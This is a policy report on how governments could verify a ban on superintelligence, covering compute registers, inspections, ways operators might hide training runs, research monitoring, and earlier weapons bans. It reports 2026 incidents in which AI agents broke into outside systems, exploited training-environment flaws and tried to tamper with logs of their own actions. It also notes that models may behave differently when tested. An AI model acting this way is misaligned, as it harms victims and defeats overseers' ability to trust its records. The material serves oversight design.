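The reporting threshold is badly designed. If the Home Secretary set it at 1% of a company's chips, a company with 500,000 chips would not have to report a customer using 5,000 of them, though that customer could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six days. A customer could also stay below the threshold by dividing its work among several suppliers. Setting the threshold in chip-days, and having the Home Secretary add up each customer's total across suppliers, would fix both problems.

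The returns would also show too little about developers that own their data centres. The draft treats anyone who "controls" computing as a supplier, so such a developer would have to declare its total capacity if the Home Secretary designated it. But the other questions concern computing that a supplier makes available to somebody else, so the developer could reasonably argue that they did not cover its own training runs, which are the most likely to break the ban.

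Suppliers must record a customer's purpose only "so far as is known", and they are not required to ask. It is also unclear whether an American cloud company that rented chips in Virginia to a laboratory in London would be supplying them in the United Kingdom. A supplier that failed to keep proper records would face a civil penalty, for which the draft sets no amount. Giving false information to conceal something could lead to two years in prison.

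### Finding a site from outside

Registers and returns depend on honest reporting, so inspectors need other ways to find chips. Satellites can photograph large data centres and their electrical substations, and detect the heat they give off. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s. Each H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the server, so such a site would draw about 14 megawatts. Inspectors could compare electricity records with the register and visit any large user whose consumption looked odd, including aluminium smelters, which use enough power to supply a hidden data centre.

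Scher and Thiergart are less confident. Satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data centre holds AI chips or ordinary servers. They think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, which would draw about seven megawatts, no more than many factories do. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a government might have to find many modest clusters instead of one huge one. Scher and Thiergart would therefore concentrate on tracking chips and search for buildings as a supplement.

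Caution is justified if the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, because 5,000 chips could reach it in six days. The same cluster would take 58 days to reach the American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so investigators would have more time to notice it.

### Inspecting the site

At a declared site, inspectors would first check that a random sample of the registered chips was there. If an owner has secretly moved 500 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, because 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95. If the owner has moved only 100, the inspector has to look for about 300 to have the same chance. Those 100 chips would need more than nine months to complete a banned run, so a visit every six months would probably catch the owner in time. A larger number of chips would finish sooner, so inspectors would have to come more often or install cameras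 and monitor the exits.

Section 25 of ControlAI's draft would let British inspectors enter business premises at a reasonable time, without a warrant, and copy records. They could also demand access to an AI system and test it without letting the company watch or record. Refusing without a reasonable excuse would be a crime, with a maximum sentence of two years.

Inspectors could visit designated suppliers routinely, but for most other sites the Home Secretary would need reasonable grounds to suspect an offence. An inspector with no information about a small private cluster would have no grounds to enter it. Staff might provide that information, as the next section discusses.

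The closest U.S. comparison is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the Senate in March 2026, six months before his superintelligence ban. It would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs and the effects of data centres on local communities. It covers sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts if they have liquid cooling or racks that can draw at least 20 kilowatts each. It also covers smaller sites if their owners use them to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define.

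A 20-megawatt site can power about 14,000 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in two days. A monitoring body that relied on the power limit alone would therefore miss sites that could exceed Scher and colleagues' compute limit within a week.

S. 4214 would require the Energy Secretary to publish a quarterly report on every AI data centre. The reports would cover subjects such as electricity, water, noise and wages, but would not have to include chip counts or training runs. Electricity use alone would not reveal a banned run. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses about one gigawatt-hour, roughly 2% of what a 20-megawatt site consumes in a quarter at full power.

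The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, require written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on compliance, but only to enforce the construction moratorium and the quarterly reports. An inspector checking whether an owner had upgraded a site might count its chips, but would have no clear right to ask what they were computing. The bill also sets no penalties of its own, and the threat of losing a permit would do little to deter a company that didn't plan to build. Congress could make the bill much more useful for enforcing a ban by requiring the reports to cover chip counts and large training runs.

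The bill would also ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to countries without comparable laws. This would restrict the legal supply of new American chips to most of the world but would not affect chips already there.

### Checking what the chips are computing

A data centre that runs existing models for customers may use the same chips as one that trains a new model, so inspectors also have to find out what each site is doing. The basic method is compute accounting, in which the operator lists every job and inspectors verify enough of them to show that the unverified chip-time is too little for a banned training run.

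In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 300,000 chip-days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 29,000, so inspectors must account for just over 90% of the chip-days to rule out a hidden run. At a site with 100,000 chips, they must account for 99%. Small errors in this accounting could therefore hide a banned run. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give an example in which an operator declares 10²⁵ FLOP but the chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of this repetition. An operator who exaggerated the repetition by 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could hide five banned runs.

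Inspectors can verify a training run by repeating part of it. The operator saves copies of the model at intervals, along with the training data and settings. Inspectors then choose a few segments, run them again and check that they get the same results. This takes much less computing than the original run, but it exposes the model and code, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The United States and China would first need a data centre that both trusted, with chips that neither suspected the other of altering.

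Inspectors could check for prohibited training while learning less about the model if they measured power use and network traffic instead of reading code. Training and ordinary use produce different patterns, but an operator willing to train more slowly could disguise training as ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors watch the site run its usual approved jobs and record the patterns, then ask to see the code only if later measurements differ.

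A third approach is to make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups have to exchange corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 200 billion parameters, each set of corrections takes up about 400 gigabytes. Sending one set over a connection of one gigabit a second takes 53 minutes, so a run with 100,000 exchanges would spend ten years sending corrections. Text services could still run, because an answer to a customer takes a fraction of a second to send. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing any code. But the limit would hinder services that handle a lot of video, and it becomes less effective as developers find ways to train with fewer exchanges.

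Eventually, a secure processor in or beside each chip could record the chip's work or refuse jobs that the monitoring body had not approved. Chips could also confirm their location by answering signals from servers in several countries, since the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. Both methods fail if the owner can tamper with the processor or copy the secret key that identifies the chip.

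In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart rated how feasible each method was and estimated how long it would take to prepare, assuming that a state might spend billions of dollars trying to defeat it.

| Method | What inspectors would learn | Feasibility | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who should have which chips, and where | High | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips on site | Whether the registered chips are there | High | Under 1 year |
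| Satellite images | Where large sites are | High | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections | That the chips can't easily join a large training run | High | Under 1 year |
| Power and network patterns | Whether the site is running its usual approved jobs | High | Under 2 years |
| Location signals | Roughly where each chip is | High | 2–4 years |
| Compute accounting | Whether enough unexplained chip-time remains for a banned run | Medium | Under 1 year |
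| Repeating part of a job | Whether the operator described the job correctly | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Secure monitoring processors | What each chip is doing | Medium | 2–5 years |

The longer estimates assume that somebody does the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on on-chip security features. Baker and colleagues concluded that a state could probably evade monitoring based on chips and sensors until researchers solve several remaining problems. They designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for several months. Five thousand chips perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations in three months, so these methods suit the American threshold better than a limit of 10²⁴.

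A ban starting in 2027 would therefore have to rely mainly on registers, chip counts, cameras and limits on connections. Where these were not enough, Scher and colleagues' draft would require the owner to switch off the chips until inspectors had a method that worked. Domestic enforcement should be easier, because a company has fewer ways than a state to deceive inspectors and less control over what its employees tell them.

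### How a fixed threshold erodes

A FLOP threshold stays the same while developers learn to do more with each operation. If algorithms become r times more efficient each year, a training run in t years will achieve as much as one rᵗ times larger today. After three years, the same amount of computing will do 27 times as much if efficiency triples each year, and 216 times as much if it grows sixfold each year.

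A legal run of just under 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, or 2.2 × 10²⁶ at the faster rate. Work that now takes 16 chips five years would take the same chips 67 days, or about eight days at the faster rate. To prevent this, the monitoring body would have to keep lowering both the training threshold and the size of cluster that owners must register. At the slower rate, a threefold gain each year, the registration limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, and inspectors would have to monitor powerful home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway, so their draft also restricts research into better algorithms.

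Researchers disagree about the rate. The figure of three, which Scher and colleagues use, comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues. They estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had risen to about four. Six is above the study's range, but it's a sensible case to plan for now that AI systems do some of the research.

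In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models. They attributed most of the measured gain to the adoption of the transformer, the design behind current language models, and found that its advantage grows with the size of the training run. If they are right, the calculation for 16 chips is too pessimistic, and inspectors would have longer before they had to worry about home computers. But progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or two years' normal progress. Another such invention could make a threshold obsolete before anyone had revised it.

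Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Developers would have to submit their code for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, which would also let inspectors see how efficiency was changing. A threshold in an Act of Congress would be harder to change unless the Act let the regulator lower it.

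### Computing after the initial training

Developers can also improve a model by training it further after the initial run. By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone could download many of them, and inspectors cannot recall downloaded copies, so the draft limits further training to 10²³ FLOP.

The registration rule offers much weaker protection here. Reaching 10²³ FLOP takes about 2,900 chip-days, which is six months on 16 unregistered chips, or 73 days on Scher and colleagues' faster assumptions. Limits on connections may not help much either, because this kind of training often consists largely of generating and scoring answers, which looks like ordinary use.

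A finished model can also solve harder problems by using more computing on each answer, which doesn't count towards any of the training thresholds because it doesn't change the model's parameters. Scher and colleagues considered this gap acceptable in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence simply by running. That is much harder to assume now that Anthropic has reported that Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research.

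If running a model can advance banned research, inspectors have to monitor every copy. Scher and Thiergart think the best chance of doing this would be to keep the model's parameters in a few very secure data centres and monitor those closely. They warn that security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the parameters could take many years to develop. It is already too late to confine models that anyone can download.

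## Detecting prohibited research and capabilities inside companies

Inspectors who counted every chip and every large training run would still miss much of what improves AI models. Researchers test new ideas in experiments far smaller than any proposed limit on training, and models can pick up dangerous abilities during training that the law allows.

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites Peter Barnett's estimate that developers worked out about half of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or around 10²¹ FLOP. At 40% of peak speed, eight chips do that much computing in less than four days. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 would not require clusters that small to be registered, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find them all. However, many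 ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so developers have to test an idea on more chips before using it, and inspectors are more likely to notice those tests.

Progress can also speed up inside a company without a matching change in its use of chips. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. In November 2026 it concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Both figures are very uncertain, and METR thought the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. An inspector who looked only at the size of Anthropic's training runs would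 probably have missed the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic had not released the models behind the speed-up, so outsiders could not have found it by testing them either.

### Watching the research itself

Scher lists 28 methods that could help governments check that nobody is doing banned research, but does not say which research they should ban. The table covers the main methods. He discusses privacy and trade secrets for only some of them, so much of the third column is inferred from what inspectors would see.

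| Method | What inspectors would see | Cost in privacy and trade secrets | How far Scher thinks it would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistle-blowers | What staff know about a secret project | Low | Among the best ways to find secret projects, and easy to set up |
| Intelligence gathering | Communications, payments, hiring and chip rentals | High for anyone under surveillance | Also among the best, though AI research is harder to spot than past weapons programmes |
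| Interviews | Researchers' accounts of their recent work | Moderate | Easy to set up, but nobody has shown that lie detectors are reliable |
| Search warrants | Premises, files and computers | High, but only for suspects | Useful because researchers tend to write down their ideas and results |
| Automated code review | A developer's code, experiment logs and documents | Low if people see only what the software flags | Among the best for known developers, if nobody can fool or bypass the software |
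| Resident auditors | Daily work inside the company | High | Stronger evidence than records the company supplies on request |
| Monitoring software on work devices | What staff do on their computers | High for staff | May also need secure offices without personal devices |
| Registration of research plans | Experiments before they start | Reveals the company's research agenda | Mainly prevents accidental violations, and leaves deliberate violators fewer excuses |
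| Statements signed by several employees | What staff are willing to sign | Very low | Cheap, but ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Monitoring the use of models | Users' requests and the models' answers | High for customers unless software does the reading | Must cover almost all relevant chips, and users can disguise their requests |
| Review of training code | Methods used in declared training runs | Exposes new methods unless software does the reading | Keeps the results of secret research off declared chips, but not off hidden ones |

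In automated code review, an AI system would read all the code a developer's staff wrote and alert an inspector only when it found something suspicious, such as a new training algorithm. Inspectors would have to make sure that the company submitted all its code and that the AI was competent and honest. The more false alarms the AI raised, the more trade secrets inspectors would see. If a developer made 20,000 changes to its code each week and the AI wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to read 200 innocent changes a week, some of them valuable to a competitor.

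None of this helps with a data centre that inspectors don't know about, which Scher considers the hardest problem. For now, a secret project needs skilled people as well as chips. Scher thinks there may be only tens of thousands of researchers able to advance frontier AI, few enough for a government to keep track of. He guesses that criminalising the research would cut the effort put into it to 1–10% of its present level. Once AI systems can do most of the research themselves, a secret project will need only chips, and there may be no researchers who could be interviewed or have second thoughts.

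Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Software that reads every researcher's work could also find critics of the government, so the law would have to limit what inspectors may look for. Section 37 of the British draft partly does this by letting officials use what they learn only to carry out the Act or to investigate and prosecute offences under it.

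Trade secrets also limit what inspectors can publish. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report, and METR said the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but he is probably right. A public monitoring body would have the same difficulty, because the details that would let outsiders check its findings are often those that would help someone break the ban.

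### The tools in the British draft

ControlAI's draft starts with how developers train their models. Under section 13, the Home Secretary would prescribe precautions against material improvements in precursor skills, such as hacking. Developers would have to:

- filter their training data
- make sure that training does not reward behaviour that builds these skills
- identify and manage other abilities that could carry over into them

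Before making the rules, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament what danger each precaution addresses and how it should help. She or he would then have to review that explanation at least every six months.

The rule about rewards addresses a problem that has already occurred. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded its agents during training for exploiting flaws in their environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had not intended to teach them this. An inspector could have discovered these rewards only by studying the training records or the agents' behaviour.

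Section 13 does not expressly require developers to keep such records or report their test results. Section 25 allows routine inspections of anyone with "monitoring obligations under section 13", but section 13 contains no such obligations. Regulations might add them, though a developer could object that section 13 lets ministers prescribe only precautions. Without them, inspectors could not enter a company just because they suspected it had ignored the precautions, because the suspicion must concern developing a superintelligence or automating AI research.

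Missing records would also weaken the ban on automated AI research, which depends on whether a person approved each stage in advance. The draft does not require companies to record these approvals. Under section 27 the Home Secretary could order a company to preserve its records, but this would not help if the company had never made any. A company could therefore make a conviction much harder by keeping no records, without breaking any rule. Parliament could fix this by requiring developers to log who approved each stage, when, and what they had read beforehand.

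Section 23 would encourage companies to report their own accidents. A company would have to show that it had taken prescribed measures to avoid committing an offence, so it could not skip the precautions and then escape punishment by confessing. But a company with a serious violation may therefore have the least reason to report it. Companies could also reduce their liability by giving useful evidence against another offender before coming under investigation themselves. Competition authorities use a similar incentive to break up cartels, and it could work well in an industry with so few frontier developers.

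The draft doesn't require companies to report accidents, but California's 2025 law, SB 53, does. Large frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or sooner if someone is in imminent danger of death or injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). They must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, from the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The public cannot obtain the incident reports, and CalMatters (2025) found that even the copies for legislators and the governor may omit what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES will report on the incidents it learns about.

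Whistle-blowers matter most when a company is hiding something. Section 24 of the British draft would give them a secure, anonymous channel to a law enforcement authority and make retaliation a crime. It would also grant immunity to people who report in good faith and have taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

As drafted, however, the immunity covers only prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4, on enforcement. The offences of developing a superintelligence and automating AI research are in Parts 2 and 3. An engineer who reported their own project might therefore be confessing, without protection, to a crime that carries a life sentence. Their lawyer could argue that liability for helping with an employer's offence arises under section 22, which is in Part 4, but few engineers would want to rely on that. ControlAI presumably meant "under this Act", and Parliament should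 change the wording.

The draft also offers whistle-blowers no reward. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under the British draft, a company with a worldwide turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of £1 billion, so a 10% reward would be £100 million. That would compensate most engineers for losing their job and the value of their shares, though it would also attract some false reports.

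### What a capability test can prove

Inspectors who tested a model unobserved under section 25 could also forbid the company from keeping a copy of the test. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them while leaving the underlying ability intact. Inspectors would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the company used.

The secrecy would make the results harder to use in court. The Home Secretary could disclose only general conclusions that revealed nothing about the test, but a defendant facing life in prison would want to challenge how inspectors had reached them. Section 37 lets prosecutors use what inspectors find, but the draft does not resolve the conflict between that section and the secrecy section. A judge might exclude the evidence, or the prosecution might have to drop the case to protect the test.

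Keeping the company's staff away also removes people who might notice an accident. During the tests that led to Anthropic's three breaches, neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, noticed that the models could reach the internet. Government testers would handle equally dangerous models, so they would need their own secure systems and someone watching each test as it ran.

A successful test is strong evidence that a model has an ability. A model that breaks into a realistic copy of a company's network without help has shown it can do so, whatever its developer claims. A failed test is much weaker evidence that a model lacks the ability. A model that fails all of 100 attempts could still have a true success rate of 3%, because a model with that rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, anyone who ran it 10,000 times could expect about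 300 successes.

More attempts would narrow that margin, but they would not show whether the inspectors had seen the model's best performance. The same model might succeed with clearer instructions, better software tools, more computing for each answer or a little further training. Inspectors can try some of these but not every combination, and somebody may find a better method after the test. Scher says it isn't currently feasible to determine the upper limit of what a model can do. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and METR (2026) warned that this could have weakened the results of Anthropic's own safety assessment.

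Tests could still help inspectors decide where to look. If a ban stopped both larger training runs and research into better methods, models should more or less stop improving, and a sudden jump in ability would suggest that someone was cheating. But researchers can't yet reliably predict how much ability a given amount of training will produce, so Scher would treat a jump as a reason to investigate, not as proof. A monitoring body should be even more careful about treating a model's failure on a test as proof of compliance.

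### How the breaches of 2026 came to light

Break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models into other organisations' systems show who notices when an AI system does something its developer did not intend, though no ban on superintelligence was in force at the time.

| Breach | When it happened | Who discovered it | When the authorities were told | Who checked the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
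| Hugging Face, by OpenAI's models | 8–13 July | Hugging Face. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face, which did not know whose model was responsible | METR and Redwood Research, for 7–13 July only. Hugging Face investigated its own systems |
| Australian Medicare statistics portal, by an OpenAI agent | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September, by OpenAI | Services Australia, which runs Medicare, and the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency |
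| Three organisations, by Anthropic's models | From April | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic mentioned no report to an authority. It notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July | Irregular took part in Anthropic's review. Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR |

Of these victims, only Hugging Face is known to have caught the intrusion itself. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had told law enforcement agencies about an attack by AI agents but did not know which model powered them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. After an internal alert on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were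 responsible.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find out. According to The Next Web, an internal team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and staff let the test continue after another alert on 27 June. A monitoring body that received the same alerts might have made the same mistake, but both organisations would have had to make it for the warnings to be missed.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to examine only the events of 7–13 July, so they could not establish what happened outside those dates. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' activity from that period, including the agents' reasoning. Forlini reported that they found the agents had tried to tamper with the logs of their own actions. A law that relied on company records would therefore have to require copies that the models could not access.

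Hugging Face's discovery led to others. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own tests two days later. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs, found the first signs of trouble that day and had identified all three breaches by the next. The earliest evidence had been in its files since April. Neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything.

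The search was quick but missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic discovered in August. Its wider review covered roughly 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. No monitoring body could read that many by hand, but one with the right to run its own automated searches could have found some of these breaches months earlier, without waiting for a scandal at another company.

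The Medicare breach took longest to reach the authorities. OpenAI found it during a review of billions of agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August, 55 days after it happened. It emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia 29 days later. Staff there first saw the message almost 36 hours after it was sent, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which drew on documents released to the Australian parliament. The Signals Directorate learned of the breach on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of it on 19 September. A monitoring body would need a dedicated reporting line, with staff on duty who could recognise a serious report.

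On 16 September OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour by its models under a new reporting framework, but the Medicare breach did not appear to be among them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI reports cases affecting outsiders more slowly for security reasons. Security may justify delaying a public announcement, since describing an unrepaired weakness could help other attackers, but it does not justify a delay in telling the victim or a regulator in confidence.

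If a deadline like California's had applied to the Medicare breach and the clock had started on 12 August, it would have expired on 27 August. The deadline would not have affected the first 55 days, because the clock starts only when the company discovers the incident. A developer could therefore delay its reports indefinitely by not looking for incidents. A law that requires developers to report incidents must also require them to search for incidents at fixed intervals, using methods that inspectors can check.

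Monitoring also has to cover models that a company never releases. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, but The Next Web pointed out that this duty applies only once a model is on the market. OpenAI said that an internal research model was mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. A developer trying to build a superintelligence might also keep it internal throughout development.

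Once the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach, it could check much of OpenAI's account against the portal's logs. Hugging Face could do the same with its servers. A company that secretly improved its model's ability to hack, or let AI systems run its research, would leave no such evidence on anyone else's computers. Unless an employee came forward, inspectors would have to find the evidence in the company's own records.

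## How earlier bans on dangerous technologies were monitored

Governments have banned or tightly restricted several dangerous technologies, including nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the cloning or genetic editing of humans. People broke most of these bans, and routine inspections rarely caught them. Violations usually became known through defectors, intelligence agencies, a change of government, journalists or scientists measuring the atmosphere.

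### Nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, allows only five of its members to have nuclear weapons. The others must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that none has been diverted to make bombs. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a first bomb, and it plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much.

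Before the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. They checked little more than a quarter of the site, according to Thorne's *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992). *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol* points out that some of Iraq's secret weapons programme went on in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting. The inspectors tracked the declared material but in practice had no way to look for anything else.

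After Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare everything and let inspectors go wherever they needed. Jacques Baute, a veteran of the inspections, called these "dream conditions for verification" in an interview for PNNL, an American national laboratory. Even so, the first team found only wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. Its best clue was at Tarmiya, where Iraq claimed to make transformers. The plant had an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which made no sense for a transformer factory. An unexplained power supply could also reveal a hidden data centre.

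Reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the inspectors had left. Veterans of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, helped to work out that Tarmiya was a plant for enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s. According to Thorne, the next team arrived unannounced at a military camp and was refused entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with the enrichment equipment.

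Within days Iraq admitted to the programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported. In September 1991, again acting on intelligence, inspectors seized papers on bomb design from two buildings in Baghdad, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in the car park for days to get the papers back. The discovery depended on Iraq's defeat in war, foreign intelligence and a right of entry that no country would grant voluntarily.

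*Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a paper from Brookhaven National Laboratory, recounts how the IAEA spent five years rethinking its methods. The result was the Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved on 15 May 1997. A country that signs it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including research and manufacturing that involve no nuclear material. The agency can question whether the description is complete and visit many more places to check. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that the protocol is voluntary. In 2024 it was in force in 137 states, and the IAEA concluded for 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use. It had not yet reached that conclusion for the other 62, though it had not accused them of cheating.

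IAEA inspectors caught North Korea lying about its past plutonium production. In 1992 it told the agency that it had separated plutonium from spent fuel only once, in 1990. Plutonium partly decays into americium, another element, at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when someone separated a batch. The agency's samples from a declared site pointed to several separations over several years, and the operator could not explain away this physical evidence. North Korea still tested a bomb in 2006 because other governments failed to stop it.

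In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret enrichment site at Natanz. IAEA inspectors went there the following year, but they have since lost much of their access in Iran. A year after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA was still asking Iran to account for its enriched uranium and let inspections fully resume, according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

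### Chemical weapons

In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, Lord Hunt cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as proof that countries can agree on a ban in difficult times, and said that more than 98% of the world's nations had ratified it (Hansard, 2026). The convention is also the closest precedent for inspecting a large commercial industry, because ordinary factories use many of the chemicals that weapons makers need.

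Members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague declare their weapons and relevant chemical plants to it. Its inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and visit the plants. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student conference, and the United States destroyed the last of that stock in July 2023. The American Chemical Society reported that inspectors made more than 5,500 visits in over 80 countries between 1997 and June 2014, and had been to over 2,000 of the more than 5,000 declared industrial sites. Inspectors use these cooperative visits to check what a country has declared.

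The convention provides challenge inspections for undeclared sites. Any member can ask for an inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused country can't refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can block the request only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused country may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, though it can then keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to four and a half days and cover sensitive equipment.

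OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no country had requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years but never asked for an inspection there. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one in 2018 instead of launching air strikes. A country that requests an inspection risks having to reveal its intelligence, the inspectors may find nothing, and the accused country may demand an inspection in return. Governments have preferred to send the OPCW on special missions, including to Syria, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain.

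Only member states can start an OPCW investigation. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), the director-general reminded members that staff cannot start one on their own. A ban on superintelligence that copied this rule would probably have the same result, particularly if the main suspects were the United States and China. The monitoring body should be able to order an inspection itself.

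Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a nerve gas attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. Inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities it declared, and other countries destroyed the chemicals that left Syria in 2014. But for more than a decade, inspectors could tell that Syria's declaration was incomplete and could not find the missing weapons. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), they had raised 26 problems with the declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven.

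After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, Syria's new authorities let inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) into sites that had been closed to them, handed over boxes of documents and arranged interviews with people from the old chemical weapons programme. The OPCW now suspects that more than 100 locations were connected to the programme, besides the 26 that Syria had declared. If all of them prove relevant, Assad had declared about a fifth of the programme's locations.

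In May 2026 inspectors in Syria found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were the same types as those used at Ghouta in 2013 and in two attacks in 2017, according to Military Times' *Hidden chemical weapons sites emerge in Syria amid fragile security transition* (2026). By then 75 undeclared cylinders had also disappeared from a site near Aleppo that Syria's army had reported to the OPCW, and the army was investigating.

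Russia's case is similar. It finished destroying its declared stockpile, under OPCW verification, in September 2017. Less than six months later, Russian operatives used the nerve agent Novichok in the English city of Salisbury. The attack later led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, as the British government noted in DESNZ's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Russia denies responsibility. British scientists identified the poison in samples from the victims and the scene, and OPCW laboratories confirmed the finding. None of this evidence came from the years of inspections in Russia.

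A national inspector monitoring a company would be in a stronger position than the OPCW was in Assad's Syria. If a developer's records contained unexplained gaps, a British court could issue a search warrant, and the police could carry it out.

### Biological weapons

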